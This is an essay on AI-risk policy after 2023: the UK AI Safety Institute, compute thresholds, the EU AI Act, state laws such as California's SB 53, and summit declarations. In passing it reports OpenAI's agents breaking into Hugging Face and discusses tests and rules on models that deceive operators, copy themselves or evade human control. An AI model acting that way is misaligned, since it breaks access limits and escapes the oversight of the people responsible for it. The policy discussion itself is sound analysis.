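The institute opened on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described the change as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". The taskforce's research team, chair and advisory board moved to the institute. The department kept two of the taskforce's original jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capability. Ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

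| | Funding announcement, April 2023 | Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Founding paper, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build and adopt AI, with safety as a source of trust | Understand and test new models | Minimise surprise from rapid advances |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Yes, as an unlikely extreme | Yes, as one of four subjects for testing |
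| Extinction | No | Yes, in a quotation | No |

### Did the speech cause the institute?

The speeches about extinction cannot have prompted the taskforce, because its funding came before any of them. The timing is less clear for the institute, because Sunak gave the warning and announced the institute in the same speech. Work on the institute must have begun earlier, so that speech cannot have prompted it. Von der Leyen's speech was also too late, as it came six days after the taskforce took its new name. Guterres's speech of 18 July was early enough, but he was asking for a UN body.

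The reasons in the founding paper do match those in the speech. The paper reported that "some experts" feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". It set out plans to test whether models could deceive the people running them, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to intervene, and perhaps to track whether AI could help to build more powerful AI. Donelan admitted in her foreword that some of the risks were contentious, then quoted I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

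Sunak told the Royal Society that the institute would "advance the world's knowledge of AI safety" and would examine, evaluate and test new types of AI to understand "what each new model is capable of". The same phrases appear in the institute's founding paper. Either the same people drafted both texts or one set of drafters copied the other, so the match is not a sign that the speech persuaded anyone.

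The work was also well under way by October. The taskforce had a chair, a board, a research team and a promise of access to the companies' models. At most, the speech and the summit a week later gave officials a deadline and made it embarrassing for the government to let the taskforce lapse. That may partly explain the promise of money for the rest of the decade.

### What the taskforce would have become

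Without the extinction argument, the taskforce would probably have followed the April announcement by buying AI systems for hospitals, schools and government offices, trying them out, and keeping a team working on their reliability. It might also have tried to build a British language model, as the AI Council wanted, but this is less likely. Tech Monitor reported in spring 2023 that Sunak would not commit the taskforce to a national model, nicknamed BritGPT.

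Some kind of testing would probably have begun without the speeches. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with close links to the Labour Party, also wanted a national laboratory to "test, understand and control AI", according to *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. The intelligence agencies already had reasons to care about AI and hacking, and the founding paper's argument that only governments hold the secrets needed to test for national security risks does not depend on extinction risk. A laboratory that started from those concerns would have looked at weapons and cyberattacks, but it seems less likely that it would have made loss of control one of its four subjects in its first year.

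The argument therefore seems to have mattered more than the speeches. Sunak has traced the institute to his meeting with the three company heads in May, telling The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. The meeting can't explain the funding, which he had announced a month earlier, but it fits the change of purpose that followed.

### Institutes in other countries

Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech. The Commerce Department placed the institute in its standards agency. Officials in both countries had probably been planning at the same time, because six days is very little time to copy an idea from a speech. Harris did say that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could endanger humanity's existence. She added that an old man who lost his health insurance because of a faulty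 algorithm also faced an existential threat.

Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute in a government information technology agency. Its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had spent 2023 promoting a code of conduct for AI developers among the G7 countries. By November 2024 Britain's institute had nine counterparts in an international network, which met for the first time that month. The members included Japan, Canada and Singapore, whose leaders gave none of the main speeches of 2023 on extinction or loss of control.

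The two other leaders who had spoken most plainly did not set up early institutes like Britain's. Von der Leyen's Commission joined the network through its AI Office, whose main job is to apply the EU's AI Act. Netanyahu had warned that machines might one day control people, but Israel was not among the first ten members. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists Israel among the countries that have since set up institutes, along with Germany, Brazil and China.

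So a leader's talk of extinction was neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to set up an institute. Imitation of the British institute explains more. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. If the extinction argument shaped the British institute, it also had some indirect influence on the copies.

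### After the speakers left office

The institute survived Sunak's defeat in the general election of July 2024. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, according to TIME. It often kept the results private, and outsiders could not tell whether the companies had acted on them.

Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, that the new name better reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

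At the end of the letter, Kyle cited the international scientific report that Bengio leads and wrote that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country could not ignore them. This is close to a 3 in the list of grades, though Kyle was a minister and not a leader. The institute no longer covered bias, which Sunak had named as one of its subjects in October 2023, but it still covered loss of control after Sunak had left office and the institute had dropped "safety" from its name. AISI now lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Its autonomy research includes whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

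The American institute changed more. In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American bodies still work together, and in the summer of 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

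Britain's AISI is much larger than America's CAISI. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026, The Star reported, or roughly a ninth as much. The British government has also moved AISI from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister.

### Access to the models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and the terms have favoured the companies from the start. After Sunak announced the access deal in June 2023, his officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. The officials found they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake, according to TIME. The companies did agree not to keep logs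 of the tests, so that their staff could not see what the government was looking for and adjust a model to pass.

Labour had promised to strengthen the institute by giving it a basis in law (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, Clark answered for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power, and its researchers did not receive information on how companies trained their best models.

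MPs were growing impatient by September 2026. In a letter that the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford, once Sunak's summit representative, had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic while still chairing the research agency ARIA.

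Three days later Liam Byrne complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne's committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work, but got no reply until that week. The date it was offered fell in a recess, when its members would be away.

The same week, the press reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Five months earlier, AISI had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. The government pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns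 of catastrophe*.

Anthropic may have had little choice. On 25 September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies".

On 12 October Narayan said that AISI would keep its early access after all, and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. He was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

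## Did the speeches of 2023 lead to binding rules?

Mostly, they did not. Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted the CAIS statement in the autumn of 2023, but Sunak ruled out a quick law in the same speech, and Britain still has no AI act in December 2026. The European Union does have binding rules on the most capable models, but the Commission had proposed the law in 2021, and lawmakers were already arguing about how to treat such models when von der Leyen spoke. Joe Biden, who talked far more about deepfakes than about extinction, imposed the first binding duties tied to the size of a model, and Donald Trump cancelled them within fifteen months. Several American states now have laws that reflect parts of the extinction argument, but the sponsors took those parts more from scientists and campaigners than from any national leader.

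### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them. Testing can measure a model's capabilities directly only after training, but developers want to know their duties before they spend the money. Most of the rules in this section therefore rely on a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. Developers can estimate a model's total before training starts, usually in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication.

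Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second.

- At full speed the chips would manage 20,000 × 10^15, or 2 × 10^19 operations a second.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35% utilisation, the real rate is 7 × 10^18 a second.
- Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run takes about 5.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the American threshold of 10^26, so the company would have extra duties under the EU rules but none under the American ones. At this pace, it would cross the EU threshold on the seventeenth day and reach the American one after about 165 days.

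Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. In 2023 it was a fairly good proxy, because larger training runs had so far produced more capable models.

### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech and two days before the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to tell the government about their plans to train very large models, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could help somebody design a pathogen.

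Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could theoretically reach 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000 chips in the example would reach a fifth of that speed. A cluster at the threshold, running at 35% of its theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. These thresholds were to apply until the commerce secretary set better ones. Companies had to report, but they did not need permission to train or release models.

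The order contains one piece of the extinction argument, the loss of human control. It defined the models of concern by three examples of dangerous ability, which were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report tests of whether a model could replicate itself. But the opening section, where Biden gave his reasons for the order, is about fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and national security, and does not mention extinction or loss of control. The order also had rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which Biden justified to Congress in *House Document 118-75* as a response to malicious cyber activity.

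In public Biden was similarly cautious. Asked in April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be, but that this remained to be seen. On 1 June, two days after the CAIS statement, he told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists, and that some were very worried AI could overtake human thinking and planning. At the UN General Assembly that September he said people should govern the technology and not let it govern them. These remarks are grade 4, although the June one comes close to grade 3. When he signed the order he talked at length about deepfakes, including one of himself.

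Biden's aides described him as alarmed about AI. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had learned that a few seconds of someone's voice were enough to clone it. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which an AI escapes human control and sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried before the film, he saw plenty more to worry about. This is weak evidence that fear of a rogue AI led to Biden's executive order on AI, since most of what Reed listed involved fake images and voices. The White House had also said in July 2023 that it was drafting an order, when it announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. That was before the speeches by von der Leyen and Sunak.

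The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, in a new order whose title described the cancelled measures as "harmful", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. Congress had never voted on the duties, so Trump could end them without its approval. His June 2026 order on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation.

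### The European Union's model rules

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as choosing job applicants. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use. The member governments added articles on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the European Parliament added its own on "foundation models" in June 2023. So EU lawmakers were already working on rules for these models when von der Leyen read the CAIS sentence to the Parliament three months later.

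The rules were nearly dropped again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American ones. Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to provide technical documentation and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

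The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Biden's order had put a compute threshold into an official rule less than six weeks earlier, and the Europeans chose a threshold ten times lower. The Commission later explained that the figure captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Lawmakers had based the number on existing models rather than on a calculation of where danger begins.

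Von der Leyen's speech had no visible influence on this text. The Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, do not mention extinction when they discuss general-purpose models. One of them borrows the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control", attributes the concern to "international approaches", and also lists models that copy themselves. Concern about loss of control therefore entered European law partly through the summit that Sunak hosted, although he did not want a law. Von der Leyen's speech may still have helped those in Parliament who wanted rules for models, but the dispute that November was about French and German companies, and the three governments objected despite her speech.

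The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The British bill nobody has published

Sunak gave two reasons at the Royal Society for not rushing to regulate. He called innovation "a hallmark of the British economy" and said the government would always lean towards encouraging it. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and said the institute would build that understanding first. His position was coherent, but he did not say how much understanding would be enough, so a government can use the same reason to delay for as long as the technology keeps changing.

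Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Later that month King Charles III read out the new government's programme, which promised only to seek appropriate legislation. No bill followed. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

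In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the British policy writer Oli Ritchie says he thinks Labour should still keep the promise. Ritchie concedes that the case for it in 2024 relied on hypothetical future abilities, but models can now find thousands of software weaknesses. Ritchie compares AISI, which has no regulatory power, to a fire alarm in a building without sprinklers. The companies agreed to voluntary principles, including testing before release, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so a law could start by making those principles compulsory.

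One objection is that companies would share less with AISI if a regulator might use the information against them. Ritchie would therefore keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they share. He points out that financial regulators solved a similar problem decades ago. He also cites a December 2025 poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator, so public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle to creating one.

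Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, expected his choices in his first few months to determine much of Britain's influence over AI. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

The clearest link between the CAIS statement and a bill is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its official sponsors, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or similar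 harm.

Wiener argued that legislators had let other technologies grow unchecked and should learn from that. The bill's findings warned that AI could help to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons if it is not under proper human control. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did eight of California's members of Congress, an unusual intervention in a state bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

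Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence of where AI was heading. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener turned their recommendations into a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

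SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These companies must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the Assembly's analysts summarise as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the law, a model can create such a risk by, for example, escaping the control of its developer or user. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally, or face civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's *CA SB53*. The law lets each company choose its own safety standards. The industry had lobbied hard against earlier versions, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s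 AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost its liability provisions before it passed.

California wrote SB 53 mainly to reduce the ignorance about AI that Sunak had treated as a reason to hold off from legislating. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls the problem an evidence dilemma, because governments that act too early may lock in bad policy and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 deals with this by requiring companies to produce evidence and giving officials some power to check it.

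California's SB 53 had its first big test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state decided that the breach fell below the threshold for reporting, according to Pho. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only when it causes death or injury, and the agents had hurt nobody. So a law written partly to address loss of control did not cover an incident that Bengio called a preview of it. Wiener said Newsom should have kept the original bill. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

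New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Andrew Gounardes, its sponsor in the state senate, appealed to the developers' own testimony, as Sunak had, saying that the people who knew AI best thought the risks were incredibly likely.

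Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. It borrows heavily from California's law and adds annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a licence to train or release a model.

The Trump administration has tried to discourage laws like these. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order Trump signed in December 2025, lets federal agencies withhold some discretionary funds from states whose AI laws conflict with his policy, unless the states agree not to enforce them. It also directed the communications regulator to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act a few days later.

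### Did leaders who named extinction regulate more?

Five governments are too few to settle the question, but they don't suggest that they did.

| Government | What its leader said in 2023 | Binding rules on advanced models by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Quoted the CAIS statement (grade 1) | None |
| European Union | Quoted the CAIS statement (grade 1) | AI Act, proposed in 2021, with model duties since August 2025 |
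| Israel | Machines might control humans (grade 3) | No dedicated law; a 2023 policy left AI to existing regulators |
| United States | Serious risks and human oversight (grade 4) | Federal reporting duties from 2023, cancelled in January 2025; three state laws |
| South Korea | No major speech on extinction | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with safety duties above 10^26 operations |

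Von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the CAIS sentence, but the EU adopted binding rules and the UK did not. Von der Leyen already had a bill before the Parliament, while Sunak led a party that distrusted regulation, and his government had already chosen to rely on existing regulators. How worried each leader was had little to do with the difference. South Korea passed a law without any such warning from its president.

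Wording on loss of control appears in Biden's definition of dangerous models, the AI Act's recital and SB 53. Scientists and company staff had been pressing the point on officials in all three jurisdictions, so the shared wording is better evidence that the argument had influence than that any leader did. Each text lists loss of control alongside weapons and hacking, which were easier to defend to a sceptical legislature.

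### Do compute thresholds still catch the right models?

All of these laws depend on a training-compute threshold that lawmakers chose in 2023, and developers have since found ways to train more capable models with less compute. Anthropic published figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay.

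Critics had warned that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, noted that the compute needed for a given ability tends to halve about every 16 months. If so, what took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would take about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026, a fifth as much. A fixed threshold then misses strong new models while still covering old, inefficient ones. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold.

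Anthropic may still fall under SB 53 despite Kaplan's figures. He wrote about "most" models, and commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest ones may well have crossed the 10^26 threshold. A company with one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer in California. But SB 53 requires a transparency report for each frontier model, and a very capable model just under the threshold would not need one. That could be a serious gap if the strongest models are soon below it.

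Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, the same as Europe's. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects that a federal bill Anthropic drafted with that threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Both concerns are reasonable, but one favours a lower threshold and the other a higher one. As training gets cheaper, a low threshold catches more start-ups every year, while a high one misses more of the strongest models. A revenue test like California's protects start-ups but also exempts any small company that builds something dangerous.

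Other measures also have problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories use pretraining loss to set their pace. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and Kaplan replied that much recent progress comes from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, but on Anthropic's index of ability it scored 137 and o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures, including what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. That would track danger more closely than a single number, but a regulator could not calculate it before training starts.

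The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute to the list if it judges the model equally capable. California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make a change. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's essay, according to the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

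## Why did leaders say less about extinction in 2024 and 2025?

Leaders said less about extinction mainly because they had come to see AI as a way to make their countries richer and as a race they might lose. New governments in London and Washington strengthened this view, but the language began to weaken before either took office. It is difficult to say how much less leaders talked about extinction, because there doesn't seem to be a published count of words such as "extinction" or "catastrophic" in their speeches over these years. The official texts of the AI summits are better evidence of the change. At Bletchley Park in November 2023 governments warned of catastrophic harm, but the declaration they endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 contains neither the word "risk" nor "safety".

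### Counting the words

The UN General Debate is the obvious place to count leaders' mentions of extinction from AI, because nearly every government gives a speech there each September. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduced a searchable collection of these speeches. On average, only 39% of the speakers are heads of state or government, so the count would have to leave out speeches by ministers and diplomats.

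The published counts cover 2023 and deal with AI in general. Digital Watch (2023), a digital policy observatory, found that 39 speeches at that year's UN General Debate mentioned AI, and that all digital subjects together took up 2.51% of the text. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) describes a computer analysis of the speeches by 178 leaders and ministers, which found that their top concerns were climate, development and peace. So even at the height of interest in extinction, only about one speaker in five mentioned AI. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of the relevant passages on the forum LessWrong, shows a range of views, from Israel and Britain, which wanted serious global action, to Malta, which dismissed the danger.

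Leaders kept talking about AI after that. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, described it as a key topic of the 2024 debate. According to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80*, speakers on the first day of the 2025 debate wanted technology to remain humanity's servant, not its master, which is grade 4 wording. Without a count for each year, though, the speeches can't show a trend.

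### The summit texts

The four summits allow a closer comparison, because each ended with a text that governments had negotiated word by word.

| Summit | Strongest wording on danger | Grade | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 2 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | 4 | 10 countries and the EU |
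| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | AI that could "evade human oversight" | 3 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | 4 | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | None | 87 countries and the EU |

On 21 May 2024, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), a general statement in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The next day their ministers were far more specific. In a statement included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they warned of models that might deceive people, get round safeguards, copy themselves without permission, or help terrorists to make chemical or biological weapons.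 These risks are part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but the ministers did not draw that conclusion. The officials who understood the subject were still working on these risks, but leaders had stopped signing statements about them.

In Paris the governments commended the two earlier summits but only "note[d]" the promises that companies had made in Seoul, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They gave more space to energy, jobs and access for poorer countries, and the final statement did not mention superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had complained about the same omission in a draft that Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published before the summit. He said the heads of the companies building superintelligence admitted it could end all life on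 Earth.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris. A British government spokesman said one reason was that it did not deal well enough with national security, so Britain may have thought the text covered danger too little rather than too much.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. The declaration, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), committed them to little. In it, governments "take note" of a series of platforms and charters, nearly all voluntary, and accept that understanding AI's security aspects "remains important".

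The hosts' priorities probably mattered more than the growing number of signatories. Britain had called a summit about safety, whereas France and India wanted to discuss investment and who would share in the benefits. Wide agreement usually means vague wording, but the Bletchley declaration had the strongest wording of the five texts even though China signed it, and the Seoul leaders' text was already weak with only eleven signatories.

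### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the same summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made the most demanding promise on AI risk so far. Each agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework that explained what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text.

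Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

1. It writes this down as a threshold, with an account of how it chose it and examples of what would cross it.
2. It tests its models against the threshold before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
3. If a model comes close, the company adds protections, such as filters on answers or tighter security around the model's weights.
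4. If the protections cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the last step, the companies promised to stop, which no government had required by law. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results. It could take advice from its home government and outside evaluators, and it could withhold commercially sensitive details. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise, and they reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained why.

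The 27 countries in the ministers' statement also planned to work with companies to identify the point at which risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran an expert survey and a public consultation on the question. By February 2025, more companies had joined the commitments, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published frameworks that included thresholds. The Paris statement has no thresholds. So although the companies' promise was weak, they did more of what they had said they would do than the governments did.

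### Starmer, Vance and Modi

Keir Starmer, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2024, set out a plan for AI on 13 January 2025. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, began by describing how doctors had used AI to help treat a woman's stroke. He said the last government had been right to found the safety institute but wrong to "just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He called AI "the global race of our lives" and promised to increase public computing power twentyfold.

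Starmer complained in the speech that people too often missed a massive opportunity "because of fears of a small risk". He was talking about caution among managers of public services, though the line sounds like an answer to the extinction argument. He also said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. Sunak had given the same reason for waiting, so the policy had changed less than the tone.

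JD Vance, the American vice-president, was blunter in Paris on 11 February, three weeks after Trump had cancelled Biden's order on AI. He is not a leader in the sense used here, but he was speaking for Trump's administration. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He questioned who gained from the extinction argument, without arguing that it was wrong, and suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should check whether they would protect the public or the company. At the end he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), an online version with tidied grammar.

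Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-host, raised the extinction argument in Paris but set it aside. He said some people worried that machines would become more intelligent than humans, but only humans held the key to their shared future. He spent longer on jobs and biased data. In New Delhi a year later, he offered principles under the acronym MANAV, Hindi for "human", covering ethics, accountable governance, national sovereignty, wide access and legitimacy. These statements are grade 4 at most.

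Ursula von der Leyen's change is the most telling because she held the same job throughout. In September 2023 she read the CAIS statement to the European Parliament. In Paris she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment and said the race was far from over.

### The leaders who kept warning

António Guterres kept raising the subject. At Davos in January 2024 he listed the "runaway development of AI without guardrails" among serious, even existential threats, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That September he named AI alongside the climate crisis as an existential threat, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024). Both statements are grade 2, and he no longer cited AI's creators as he had in 2023.

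Pope Francis addressed the G7 leaders in Italy on 14 June 2024, the first pope to speak at a G7 summit. He called AI exciting and fearsome, asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He also warned that people would have no hope for the future if they lost the power to decide about their own lives and came to depend on the choices of machines. This reaches grade 3, although he was describing people handing over control, not machines seizing it. In January 2025 the Vatican published a doctrinal note, with his approval, that went further, reporting that some AI researchers saw a threat to the survival of humanity and calling for serious attention to the danger.

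Neither Guterres nor Francis had an AI industry to promote or an election to win, though neither could regulate an AI company either.

### Weighing the explanations

The explanation with the best evidence is that leaders hoped for economic growth, because they gave it as their reason. Starmer announced £14 billion of new data-centre investment in his speech. The New Delhi summit closed with "a $200 billion boost", according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Talk of human extinction does not fit easily into a speech meant to attract investors, but Sunak combined the two in 2023, so the hope of growth can't be the full explanation.

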